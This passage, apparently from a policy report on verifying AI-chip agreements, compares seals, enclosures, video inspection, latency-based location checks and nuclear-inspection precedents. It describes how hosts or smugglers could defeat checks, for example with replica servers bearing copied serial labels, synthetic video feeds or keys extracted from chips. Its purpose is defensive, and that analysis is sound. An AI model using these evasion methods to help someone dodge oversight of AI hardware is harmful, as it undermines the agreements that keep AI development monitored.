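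The table shows what a host might gain from defeating a seal or enclosure in each system. For the gateway, it shows the effect of a breach in the monitored perimeter.

| Proposal | Job of seals and enclosures | What an undetected defeat might allow | What might still expose the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| flexHEG | Protect the signing key and the readings | False reports with valid signatures | Random inspection of other enclosures |
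| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Protect cameras; help confirm that idle accelerators stay off | Unrecorded access to accelerators | Resident inspectors, power readings, reruns of declared work |
| Six layers of Baker and colleagues | Protect chips, sensors and the clusters that analyse the data | False evidence in up to three layers | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence |
| Gateway of Cankaya and colleagues | Left to those who secure the site | Results leave by an unrecorded route | Site guards and sensors |
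| Wider system of Cankaya | Extra protection for taps and other equipment | Access to a tap or its cables | Guards, cross-checks between devices, memory tests |

### Replica servers with serial-number labels

Any system that tracks accelerators has to identify them, and an American criminal case suggests how a simple tag could fail. A 2026 indictment accuses three men affiliated with Supermicro, two of them senior employees, of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) summarises the allegations. After the real equipment had gone to China, non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers allegedly replaced it during an inspection, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. The summary, first published in August 2026, mentions no plea or verdict.

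If the allegations are true, the scheme exploited the weak link between a tag and the item it identifies. A serial number on a sticker identifies only the sticker, which someone can copy or move to an empty case. A better seal might have helped if an inspector had fitted it to the real server before delivery, because anyone moving it to the replica would then have had to remove it without leaving a mark. It would not have helped if the inspector had first attached it to a replica.

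Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check company representatives' identities against names submitted in advance, examine labels for signs of tampering, and test whether the equipment works. They suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and a cryptographic signature from a powered-on chip as confirmation. A non-working replica could not produce the signature, but a working fake might if someone had already extracted the key from a real chip.

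They also rate random return requests highly, though nobody yet uses these to enforce export controls. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a chip, chosen by serial number, to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A smuggler would struggle to bring a chip back from another country in time, but embassy staff would still have to recognise a replica or a swapped label.

Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption from these requests because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. This low rate is also encouraging for sealed hardware, since a site with 40,000 accelerators would replace about 180 a year, compared with 2,000 at a rate of 5 per cent. However, newer and hotter accelerators may fail more often, and technicians also have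 to repair pumps, cables and boards.

Another method measures how quickly a chip answers a signed request from a server at a known location. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. The method doesn't work while a chip is in a warehouse or in transit. It also depends on the key inside the chip, which needs the same protection against extraction as the keys used for other signed evidence.

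Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining these methods for routine use. Response times could provide a continuous check and video could provide periodic confirmation, with visits reserved for high-risk exports and anomalies. The US agency that enforces export controls has too few resources to inspect everything, so accredited private auditors could do some of the work. They aim to make evasion more costly for companies and smugglers. A state concealing its own violations would be a harder opponent because it would have more money and control who enters its territory.

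### Inspection by video

A video inspection costs less than a visit, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a host could replace the live feed with synthetic video of a compliant facility. They want the auditor to control an encrypted stream and make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. They also want each fixed camera to be in view of another and to hold a cryptographic certificate that identifies it. They suggest adding laser scanners like the IAEA's, because the host would then have to fake several independent kinds of evidence at once.

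A certificate shows which camera produced a picture, but not whether the servers in it are real, so a host with convincing replicas might not need synthetic video. Unpredictable requests would be more useful if inspectors could check the effects with another instrument. For example, they could ask staff to unplug a particular rack and see whether its power use and network traffic stopped at that moment, since a non-working replica would have no traffic.

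Suitable cameras are also hard to obtain. Avellar and Grunewald would prefer IAEA-standard cameras, but these are not commercially available. They consider one off-the-shelf model from Axis Communications suitable because it has secure hardware and digital certificates, but they could not confirm that it embeds the time or location in its pictures. This weakens Petrie and Aarne's case for using data centres' existing cameras, which in any case belong to the host. The IAEA took about two decades to develop and install its current cameras, but an AI inspectorate with government support might save much of that time if it could buy from the same suppliers.

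### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and in some cases X-ray it. The United States also keeps two resident inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear power plants. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips come from, admits IAEA inspectors although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues caution that such precedents show a measure is politically and practically possible, but not that it will work for AI.

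The missile precedent also shows why a data centre is harder to monitor. Inspectors at the gate can look for the large vehicle that a missile needs, but weighing lorries would not reveal a model stored on a memory card.

Concentrated supply also supports the comparison. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could register and seal accelerators at a small number of factories, before a host had unsupervised access to them. Ansari warns that this opportunity may close between about 2032 and 2036, as China builds up its own industry and new methods let developers train models across scattered sites. If China joined the agreement, inspectors would have its declared factories to inspect as well, but undeclared factories would be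 the greater danger.

Chips are also harder to find than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about one with 1,000.

Because data centres hold so many secrets, inspecting nuclear warheads is a closer precedent than ordinary safeguards, and a discouraging one. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips.

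The number of seals would be another difficulty. A single cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have 25,000 sealed trays, more than the roughly 23,000 seals the IAEA had in place at nuclear facilities worldwide in 2016.

The trays would also need replacing much sooner than a cask of spent fuel, because AI chips typically last only a few years. If the host replaced a quarter of the 25,000 trays each year, inspectors would have to seal about 17 new ones a day, in addition to any they resealed after repairs. A new generation of accelerators might also need a different enclosure, with more cooling or different openings for cables, and testers would have to assess the new design. But fast replacement would let designers correct a weakness in the next generation, so an attacker would have only a few years to exploit it.
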